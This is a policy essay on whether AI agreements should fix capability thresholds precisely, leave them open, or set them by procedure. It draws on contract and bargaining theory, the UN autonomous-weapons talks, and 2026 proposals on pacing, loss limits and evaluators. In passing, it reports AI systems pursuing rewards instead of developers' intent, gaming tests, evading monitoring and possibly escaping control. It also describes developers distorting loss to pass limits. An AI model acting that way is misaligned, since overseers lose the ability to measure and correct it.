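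How hard developers bargain also depends on how long they expect the agreement to last. Better algorithms soon make a compute limit out of date, so developers have little reason to hold out for five years over a limit that will matter for only one. By Fearon's reasoning, they should fight hardest over limits that they expect to be permanent or that would lock in one company's lead. An open trigger is most useful in those cases, but the dispute it postpones will also be most severe.

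Diplomats call this kind of postponement constructive ambiguity. Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, describes it as a temporary agreement to disagree and warns that the disputed issue is likely to come back and break up the cooperation. In Verdier's model, two countries agree which of them takes the benefit in each situation that may arise and which gives way. In a situation they haven't assigned, both claim the benefit and neither gains anything. If the country that takes the benefit gains 10 and the one that gives way loses 4, each assigned situation yields 6 in total. Leaving 30 per cent of situations unassigned cuts the average to 4.2.

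Verdier's example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The American official John Bolton said there were "essentially an infinite number of potential circumstances" in which states might have to act. Washington and Moscow seem to have agreed about shipments to North Korea and Iran, though not about how urgent they were. The understanding was much less clear about Pakistan and Syria, or about boarding ships on the high seas that fly another country's flag.

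Verdier finds that loose agreements can survive if a country that gets cheated can easily find another partner. That condition is hard to meet in AI. A bank regulator may have a dozen foreign counterparts to work with, but the United States can't replace China with another country that has equally advanced models.

Negotiators may also avoid proposing a precise threshold because of what the proposal would reveal. Choi and Triantis note that a seller who asks for an exact exit clause may seem to expect trouble. The economist Rasmusen points out that proposing a clause can make the other side suspect that the proposer has private information. An AI company that suddenly asked for a limit on models that can copy themselves would invite questions about its own unreleased model.

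Choi and Triantis doubt that reluctance to discuss failure explains much about mergers, because the parties bargain openly over the fee for calling off the deal and specify it to the dollar. Similarly, the companies that made the Seoul commitments had evidently discussed stopping but hadn't agreed on when they would stop.

### Keeping the freedom to go on

A company may also want an open trigger because it intends to keep training larger models. It can take credit for signing now and argue later that its next model isn't covered. Choi and Triantis cite the legal scholar Claire Hill's version of this idea, in which a party keeps a clause vague because it expects the other side to reject its position outright and would rather have a weak argument later than a definite refusal now.

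Choi and Triantis think some commentators on mergers are confused when they claim that vague clauses strengthen both sides in later bargaining, since one side's bargaining power is the other's weakness. If both parties believe a vague word will favour them, at least one of them is wrong. The same is true of two AI companies that each expect "frontier model" to cover mainly the other's products.

An agreement can nevertheless work better for everyone if the parties keep some freedom. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when a court can't verify some part of what the parties do, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even parts the court could easily verify. One party can then withhold something the contract doesn't require if the other doesn't do its share.

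An example with two hypothetical AI developers, Alder and Birch, shows how this works. Birch first decides whether to tell Alder honestly what went wrong in its safety tests. Honesty lowers Birch's payoff by 3 and raises Alder's by 6, but no court could tell whether Birch had withheld something. Alder then decides whether to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, which anyone with the training logs can check. Staying below that limit raises Birch's payoff by 5. It lowers Alder's by 4 if Birch has kept quiet, but raises it by 1 if Birch has been honest, because Alder then knows how risky a larger model would be.

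If they sign a contract that fixes Alder's limit at 10²⁶, Birch gets the 5 whatever it does, so it keeps quiet and saves the 3. Alder expects this and would lose 4, so it refuses to sign. If they leave the limit out, Alder will hold back only when Birch has been honest. Birch then gets 2 by being honest and nothing by keeping quiet, so it is honest, and Alder gets 7. A court could have enforced the limit, but writing it down would have removed Birch's reason to cooperate.

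A later paper, *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Sanga 2017), sets out several conditions for this result. The parties must act in turn, so that Alder can respond to what Birch did. Birch's honesty must also make restraint more attractive to Alder. If Alder always lost 4 by showing restraint, it would keep training even after an honest report, and Birch would have no reason to write one. Repeated dealings can solve that problem, but only for moderately patient parties, because very patient ones would cooperate without a contract and very impatient ones would cheat anyway.

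Sanga also looked for the pattern in executives' contracts at S&P 500 technology companies. California courts won't enforce a promise not to join a competitor, while courts in most other states will. Such promises appeared in 85 per cent of contracts from outside California and 26 per cent of those from inside. Companies outside California were typically legally bound to pay departing executives a lump sum. California companies that asked for the promise almost always paid in instalments over the period it covered, on condition that the executive kept it. This condition probably made the payments unenforceable too, so either side could stop if the other did. The contracts don't show whether people kept these promises, but they are good evidence that large companies sometimes leave a term unenforceable on purpose.

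AI developers make promises that no court could verify, such as promises to test carefully or report honestly. But the theory requires Alder to be able to see whether Birch was honest even though a court can't, and rival companies rarely know each other that well. A government with evaluators inside a company is better placed to judge. The theory also applies only to contracts whose other terms are enforceable, which excludes most of the pledges that AI companies have signed. And a company that expects someone to win the race within two years may be too impatient for such an arrangement to work.

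People concentrate on whatever a contract rewards, which Rasmusen mentions as a related reason to leave out something measurable. If an agreement limits only training compute, developers will work hard to get more capability out of less compute. An open trigger gives them no single number to work around, although it also gives them less reason to change anything.

### Making a false claim expensive

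A vague clause usually leads to an expensive argument over what it means. Choi and Triantis show that this expense can be useful because it discourages people from defending a bad case, though most lawyers consider it the main drawback of a vague clause.

In their example, a seller can spend $40 million to protect her business from a shock before the sale closes. The business will be worth $100 million to the buyer if she spends the money and $50 million if she doesn't. The contract price is $100 million, but the buyer may refuse to pay if the shock has happened. The contract can define the shock by a numerical test, which costs nothing and is right 75 per cent of the time. Or it can say "material adverse change" and leave the decision to a court, which costs each side $25 million and is right only 60 per cent of the time.

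| | Numerical test | Vague clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a correct result | 75% | 60% |
| Cost to each side of using it | Nothing | $25 million |
| What the seller gets if she protects the business | $60 million | $60 million |
| What she gets if she doesn't | $62.5 million | $50 million |

Under the numerical test, a seller who neglects her business still has a 25 per cent chance of passing and collecting the full price. If she fails, she can sell for $50 million. She would get $62.5 million on average, so she does better by neglecting the business. Under the vague clause, she would have to sue to get the full price. Winning would bring her $60 million more than the damaged business is worth to her, but she would have only a 40 per cent chance of winning. Suing would therefore gain her $24 million on average and cost her $25 million. She doesn't sue, the buyer pays $50 million,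 and she would have done better to protect the business. The vague clause thus gives her a reason to protect the business without anyone going to court, even though a court would be more likely than the numerical test to wrongly side with a negligent seller.

An AI regulator could use the same logic. If it halted every model that seemed "dangerously capable" and made developers pay for a hearing to get the halt lifted, perhaps only developers with safe models would find the hearing worthwhile. A cheap test with a pass mark would let some dangerous models through by luck.

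This requires the cost of a hearing to fall within a certain range, which is 40 to 60 per cent of what is at stake if the court is right 60 per cent of the time. Below that range everyone contests the halt, and above it nobody does. For a model that would earn $10 billion, the hearing would have to cost at least $4 billion. Legal fees won't reach that, but losses from delay might. A developer that couldn't release its model during the hearing could easily lose half the model's value if rivals released better ones in the meantime.

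An open trigger also works only if the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. A seller usually knows whether she has neglected her business, but AI companies often find out what a model can do months after training it. A developer that sincerely believes its dangerous model is safe will pay for a hearing just as a developer with a safe model would. An open trigger also needs a court to interpret it. Courts can enforce the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but not the White House Accord or the Paris Call.

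Choi and Triantis concede that a precise term would work just as well if the facts were expensive to prove. The benefit therefore comes from the expense, not the vagueness, and a capability threshold with an exact pass mark and a costly evaluation could provide it too. The advantage of a vague clause can also be small. In another of their examples, where only the seller knows how bad the damage is and some cases reach court, the expected loss is $11.3 million with the vague clause and $11.88 million with the precise one.

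### Lowering the penalty for an accident

An exact threshold makes a breach obvious even when nobody intended it. Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will score 60 on a test where the agreed limit is 70, and it scores 74. The developer has clearly broken its promise. If the agreement had said "dangerous capabilities" instead, the developer could have added safeguards and argued that the model was never dangerous.

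Guzman explains why both sides might prefer the softer arrangement. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, so the other side gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty almost never pays damages. It loses reputation instead, and its partners don't gain what it loses. So when two states make a breach more embarrassing, they add a loss that one of them may suffer, with no matching gain for the other.

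In Guzman's example, each of two states gets 5 if they keep an agreement and nothing if they break it. Without a procedure for settling disputes, they keep it half the time, so the agreement is worth 2.5 to each. With a procedure, each also loses 2 in reputation if the agreement is broken. If the procedure raises compliance to 60 per cent, the agreement is worth 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4, or 2.2, and they are better off without the procedure. If it raises compliance to 70 per cent, the agreement is worth 2.9 and they should include it. The break-even point is about 64 per cent.

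Accidents make that point harder to reach, because a penalty can't deter a breach that nobody chose. With these numbers, even a procedure that prevented every deliberate breach wouldn't be worth having if unforeseen jumps in capability would break the agreement 36 per cent of the time.

States may weaken an agreement's demands for the same reason. In another of Guzman's examples, a demanding agreement is worth 100 in total if everyone keeps it. A breach would reduce that by 30 and has a 50 per cent chance of happening, so the agreement is worth 85 on average. A weaker version is worth only 95 if everyone keeps it, but the chance of a breach is 10 per cent, so it is worth 92 on average.

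Guzman writes about legal form, dispute procedures, monitoring and how much an agreement demands, and doesn't discuss vague triggers. But Guzman says the theory could cover anything that makes a promise more credible and increases the parties' combined loss from a breach. An exact threshold seems to do both.

The argument fits governments better than companies. Courts can make a company pay damages, and rivals often gain the customers it loses when its reputation suffers, so much less of the penalty is wasted. Guzman accepts that penalties are less of a problem when someone benefits from them. The calculation also includes only the parties' gains and losses. If a breach could harm millions of other people, those people could still benefit from a penalty that does two governments more harm than good.

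### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which don't define an autonomous weapon but include one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

Governments were able to define autonomous weapons, but their definitions covered different systems. A 2012 US Defense Department directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. British military doctrine from 2017 reserved the word for systems that can understand higher-level intent. China's April 2018 position paper listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to do things people didn't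 expect. A drone that circles until it detects a radar and then attacks it, unless its operator calls it back, is autonomous under the American definition but not under the British or Chinese ones.

Some governments said they were waiting for information. Russia argued in 2017 that there were no working examples of autonomous weapons to discuss and that understanding of them was still rough. That was a reasonable argument for an open term at the time, but it has weakened because drones that can finish an attack without their operator have appeared in the war in Ukraine. The United States instead told the group that year that it could make progress without a working definition.

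Disagreement over whose weapons would be restricted better explains the lack of a definition. Each definition would put different countries' weapons under any future rule, and the group decides by consensus, so a country can block a definition that covers its own weapons. If the members had insisted on a definition first, they would probably not have agreed on any principles in 2019.

Less charitably, the governments with the most advanced weapons may never have meant to accept limits. Fearon's model gives this some support. Leaders who expect that nobody could enforce an agreement have no reason to bargain seriously, and they may sign vague texts "for various political purposes". Enforcement would be hard here because an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's permission. In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to draft the elements of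 an agreement by 2026, but they didn't decide whether it would be legally binding.

Fearon describes an older case of talks that one side didn't want to succeed. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported a plan for the two superpowers to photograph each other's territory from the air. He saw it as a way to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States won the arms race. In a memo that June, he wrote that the Soviet bloc couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that expects to lead in AI could reason the same way.

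China's position complicates the less charitable reading, because it shows that a government can also avoid a commitment by being precise. In the same month as its paper, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But China defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover hardly any weapon an army would want.

What the parties arranged for the time after signing is more informative. If they really are waiting to learn something, they can say what it is, when they will decide and what rule applies until then. Without a date or an interim rule, a party that likes the delay can prolong it indefinitely, and in the option-value example the chance of the parties falling out would be far above 20 per cent.

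Recent AI texts are rather poor at preventing delay. Neither the Paris Call's evaluation framework nor OpenAI's first limit has a deadline. The EU's AI Act does much better because its compute figure applies unless the Commission decides otherwise, so a developer gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

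## The case for fixing a procedure instead of a level

The European arrangement is close to a third view of capability thresholds, in which the parties agree on a procedure instead of a level. They agree on who will decide how capable is too capable, what evidence that body will see, when its decision is due and what applies in the meantime. The level can then change as people learn more, without the parties having to renegotiate the agreement.

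### Rules, standards and the time between them

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing rather than precision. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did. The amount of detail is a separate matter, as Kaplow (2012) also explains in *General Characteristics of Rules*. The imaginary model that was the world's best at hacking escaped California's law because the rule was simple, and legislators could have covered it in advance by adding a hacking test.

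A rule usually costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Suppose a good hacking test with an agreed pass mark costs $20 million to develop, and each case decided without one costs the developer and the officials an extra $2 million in experts and lawyers. The test pays for itself after ten cases. If better models make it useless within a year, it saves money only if officials apply it to more than ten models in that year. A rule is therefore better when cases are frequent and similar, and a standard is better when they are rare or change quickly.

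Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters a great deal for AI because a court that decides in 2029 that a model trained in 2027 was too dangerous can fine the developer but can't undo a catastrophe the model has already caused.

A procedure can set the level after the parties sign but before a developer acts. If a council announces each January how large that year's training runs may be, the limit is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because developers know it before they start. But the governments that created the council didn't need to know the number when they signed.

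### What the power to raise a limit is worth

In the earlier example of two governments choosing a trigger, a low trigger was worth 7 on average and an open one was worth 10 − 15*p*, where *p* is the chance that the governments fall out. If danger turned out to begin at a high level, the governments were stuck with the low trigger and got 4 instead of 10. Now suppose there is a probability *r* that they can raise the trigger when they need to. They then get 4 + 6*r* on average in that case, which lifts the low trigger's overall average to 7 + 3*r*. An open trigger is now better only if *p* is below (1 − *r*)/5.

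| Chance of raising the limit when needed (*r*) | Average value of the low trigger | An open trigger wins only if *p* is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | Never |

Even a mediocre revision procedure removes much of the reason to leave a trigger open, because the low limit stays in force while governments quarrel over revising it. If they quarrel over an open trigger, they have no limit to fall back on.

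But the formula leaves out the chance, *m*, that the governments will raise the limit when they shouldn't. When danger begins at the low level, a mistaken increase turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10, so the average falls to 7 + 3*r* − 10*m*. With *r* at 0.8, the power to raise the limit is worth having only if *m* is below 24 per cent. For someone who is 90 per cent sure that danger begins at the low level, *m* has to be below 3 per cent. People who fear catastrophe can therefore accept a movable limit only if they trust the governments not to raise it by mistake.

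The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft make reckless increases in the threshold less likely, but they also make justified increases less likely. Deciding by simple majority would make both more likely.

### A filter with examiners behind it

The most common procedure uses a precise number to select the models that officials examine, and leaves the examiners to decide what should happen to them. Kaplow's reasoning about cost supports this division. With dozens of models already above 10²⁴ FLOP, it makes sense to sort them by a count of operations, which takes little effort. Few of those models were near the frontier, so it is feasible to give those few an examination that takes much more work.

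A filter should catch nearly all dangerous models, even if that means more false alarms, because a false alarm only leads to an unneeded examination, whereas nobody examines the models that the filter lets through. If the filter catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and the examiners recognise 90 per cent of those, the procedure stops 81 per cent. Lowering the filter's threshold so that it catches 99 per cent raises the total to 89 per cent, provided that the extra work doesn't make the examiners less accurate.

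*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among experts that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The experts disagreed more about using compute to decide which systems to examine. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), those outside the private sector averaged 0.79, while those in it averaged −0.17. Companies would have to pay for the examinations, which may explain some of the gap. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, one respondent warned that a number set too high becomes "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

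That may already be happening. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A filter set at California's figure would have missed those models. Legislators could lower the number, but better algorithms would soon make the new one too high as well. Legislators could also give officials a second way to bring a model under the law, as the EU's law does.

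### Limits with an expiry date

Parties can also set a numerical threshold for a limited time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, so a limit depends partly on the date. A level that is too dangerous in 2027 may be acceptable in 2030 if people have learned to monitor such systems by then.

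The proposals to revise compute limits every year or every two months specify how often the parties should meet. The rule for what happens if they can't agree is at least as important, because it determines who benefits from stalling.

| If there is no agreement by the date | What developers face | Who gains by stalling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit lapses | No limit | Developers that want to train larger models |
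| The limit stays | The same number, which permits more capable models each year | Developers with the most efficient algorithms |
| The limit falls by two-thirds a year | Roughly the same permitted capability | Anyone who wants a longer slowdown |

The figures in the last row assume that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Regulators would have to adjust the formula if that rate changed.

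When a temporary limit expires, the parties are in the position an open trigger would have put them in from the start. A temporary limit can still be useful, because a company that would refuse a permanent cap may accept one that lasts eighteen months.

Legislatures are poorly suited to revising a threshold often. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. A law can instead assign an agency to revise the number, while the legislature sets the timetable and the default.

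### A referee for borderline cases

An agreement could keep a vague phrase such as "frontier model" and name a body to rule on doubtful cases. A developer would describe its planned model, and the body would have to answer within a fixed period, such as thirty days. If a missed deadline counts as permission, the developer gains by overloading the body with paperwork, but if it counts as refusal, a rival government with a seat on the body gains by stalling.

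Rulings that bind in later cases gradually make a vague threshold more precise. Suppose everyone agrees that models scoring above 80 on some test are covered and models below 40 aren't, but people disagree about those in between. If the referee rules that a model scoring 60 is covered, models above 60 must be covered too, and the disputed band shrinks from 40 points to 20. Four more rulings, each on a model in the middle of the remaining band, would cut it to 1.25 points. Real models won't always score in the middle of the band, and they differ in more than one ability, but a few published decisions could still resolve much of the disagreement if they came before better models made the test obsolete.

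Drafters can make the referee's job easier. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute improve AI capabilities, so that a law or pledge could restrict them. They want experts to agree on how the definition classifies an activity even when they disagree about how much it improves capabilities. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than allow work that speeds up AI. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development if these cause too many arguments. That would restrict some useful work but leave the referee with fewer hard cases.

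### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei proposed a largely procedural law on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives five principles for American legislation on frontier AI:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of a company's own staff
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement
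- pacing the frontier of AI.

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", so the aim is to slow companies down rather than hold them at a level. The law would also leave room for a standard in Kaplow's sense, because Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). States could go further than the federal law in most areas.

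The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit, which would make a company wait after finishing a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Anthropic is also delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

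Setting a waiting period, unlike setting a capability level, doesn't require knowing where danger begins. A wait also restricts developers more as AI speeds up their work. A company that needed 120 days to develop each model, and couldn't start the next until it was allowed to use the latest, would produce about three models a year without a wait. A 14-day wait would reduce that to 2.7, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. If AI later cut development time to 20 days, the company could produce 18 models a year without a wait but only about three with a 90-day wait. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

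The length of the wait is precise, but somebody still has to decide which models trigger it. Otherwise, a company could present a large advance as a series of small updates. Kaplan's proposal could help with this. Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* four days after Amodei, in reply to Pachocki's idea of common limits, and says that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan thinks pretraining loss misses too much to be used alone. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's wait.

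Anyone who adopts several measures has to decide how to combine them. Suppose each of four independent measures misses a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If any single alarm triggers the waiting period, it applies to more than 99 per cent of dangerous models, but also to 34 per cent of safe ones. If all four alarms are required, 76 per cent of dangerous models avoid the waiting period. A false alarm here means a delay of a few weeks, so it makes sense to require only one alarm.

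According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's post also provides for outside checks, by embedded evaluators and independent testers, while neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for any. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the embedded evaluators at Anthropic would come from several organisations, verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI itself performs. These evaluators could give a decision-maker evidence, but someone would still need the authority to act on it.

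### Moving the dispute to the judge

Critics of this approach argue that it only moves the dispute, because governments and companies that can't agree on a level will fight over who sets it. Each will try to appoint people who favour the level it wanted. By Fearon's reasoning, they would also hold out longer over the make-up of a permanent body than over a single level, because that body would set every future level.

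Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, challenges Amodei's earlier plan for slowing AI, asking whether the industry should be allowed "to police and regulate itself". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the plan. Even a sincere leader in that position would find it hard to judge a rule that might make the company lose its lead.

Experts mostly share the worry about companies. Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University, surveyed 166 of the 379 people they invited in September and October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. Among participants who gave their sector, between a fifth and about a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements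 under 13 questions, including who should set thresholds, who should check them and what should happen when a system exceeds one.

| Statement | Average, from −2 to 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
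| AI companies should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement had the lowest score of all 98. Participants generally wanted several kinds of stakeholder to set thresholds together. They cared much less about numbers, and 32 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical or expressed as ranges. This is decent support for a shared procedure, but the survey measured opinions two years before the proposals of late 2026. Schuett and colleagues also caution that they did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool, so their questions may have made thresholds seem desirable.

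Defenders of procedures can reply that a judge is easier to agree on than a level because nobody knows in advance how the judge will rule. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. Short terms would lower the stakes of any one appointment, and a firm default would remove the reward for leaving a seat empty. Negotiators can also give a biased judge much less discretion by asking whether a training run exceeded the published limit rather than whether a model is too dangerous.

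A harder problem is that an honest judge may not know how to answer the broader question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that people who talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety are "putting the cart before the horse". No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a company's training may have taught its models to do well on the tests. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders couldn't tell which to believe. Cotra proposes making the evidence public enough for others to examine, so that standards don't rest on "opaque judgment". In the option-value example, this would probably make mistaken increases rarer.

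The replies work best inside one country, where a legislature can appoint the judge and courts can overrule the judge's decisions. The United States and China have no such authority above them, and neither is likely to accept a third country's decision about its best models. A panel with equal numbers from each side could settle easy cases but would often deadlock on important ones. The default number would then apply, so the two governments would have to bargain hard over it before they signed.

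## Whether capability can be measured well enough to fix a number

Before two governments can agree on a default number, they need a measure they both trust. People who would leave the trigger open often say no good measure of AI capability exists yet. The evidence on this improved in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. The main candidate measures are pretraining loss, training compute and tests of realistic tasks. They differ in what they capture, how fairly they compare different companies' models, and how easily a developer could change the figure without changing what its model can do.

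### What pretraining loss measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the model's loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities assigned in this way to every token in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

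According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI published the loss of 13 models in November 2026. It measured the loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of the models' training. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki linked certain levels of loss to the abilities that appeared at those levels. The table takes these pairings from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and adds the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with each loss assigns to the correct token.

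| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests because models soon get nearly everything right on a test, while loss has stayed useful for years. Pachocki also thinks loss gave reliable warning of new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

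Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further big changes at 0.70. OpenAI would get there from 0.732 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or 17 months at the older one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

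### Comparing loss between companies

A model's average loss per token depends partly on its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same computer program equally well, each with a total loss of 760. One tokenizer cuts the program into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, so the first model's average loss is 0.76 and the second's is 0.61. If the agreed limit were 0.70, only the second model would have crossed it.

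In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) considers this a serious obstacle to using loss as a threshold. It can distort even a single company's record. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. But evaluators can easily correct for it by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the program in the example has 4,000 characters, both models score 0.19 per character.

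Loss also depends on the test text, because some texts are easier to predict. The losses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) can't be used to judge which model is better, because each company used its own data and units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

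Testing every model on the same text would solve most of this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 downloadable models on the same texts and corrected for their tokenizers. The main result hardly changed whether the texts were mostly web pages, code or a miscellaneous mixture. So outsiders can compare loss across companies if they can run the raw pretrained models themselves, which OpenAI and Anthropic would have to let them do.

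### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but has three objections to using it alone as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for doing tasks well. The table compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The figures come from 机器之心.

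| Model | Loss | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning.

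Loss tracks ability much better when a company's later training doesn't change so drastically. 机器之心 gives the loss and ability score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher ability score. The exception is an unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. This is good evidence that loss can rank one company's models, but both figures improved through the year, so ranking the models by date would have worked about as well.

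Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among the 19 downloadable models, ability at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models. The slowdown may be smaller, since companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

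### What developers would do under a limit on loss

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse than it is. Near the end of pretraining, for example, they usually shrink the adjustments they make to the model, which lowers its loss. They could change how they do this, or train the model partly on some other objective, without making the finished product worse. Ivanov gives a more contrived example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable it is.

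Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by distorting it. A distortion of only 0.02 would have hidden nearly a year of progress at OpenAI's pre-2026 rate, or about seven weeks at the newer rate. Kaplan thinks an index of finished abilities is harder to distort, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

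Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. Companies could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and put it through far more reinforcement learning. They could even move some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the reward rather than what its developers wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use a pause in pretraining to look for better ways to train.

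As further evidence, Kaplan gives audit scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Anthropic put four models through the later stages of training together, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
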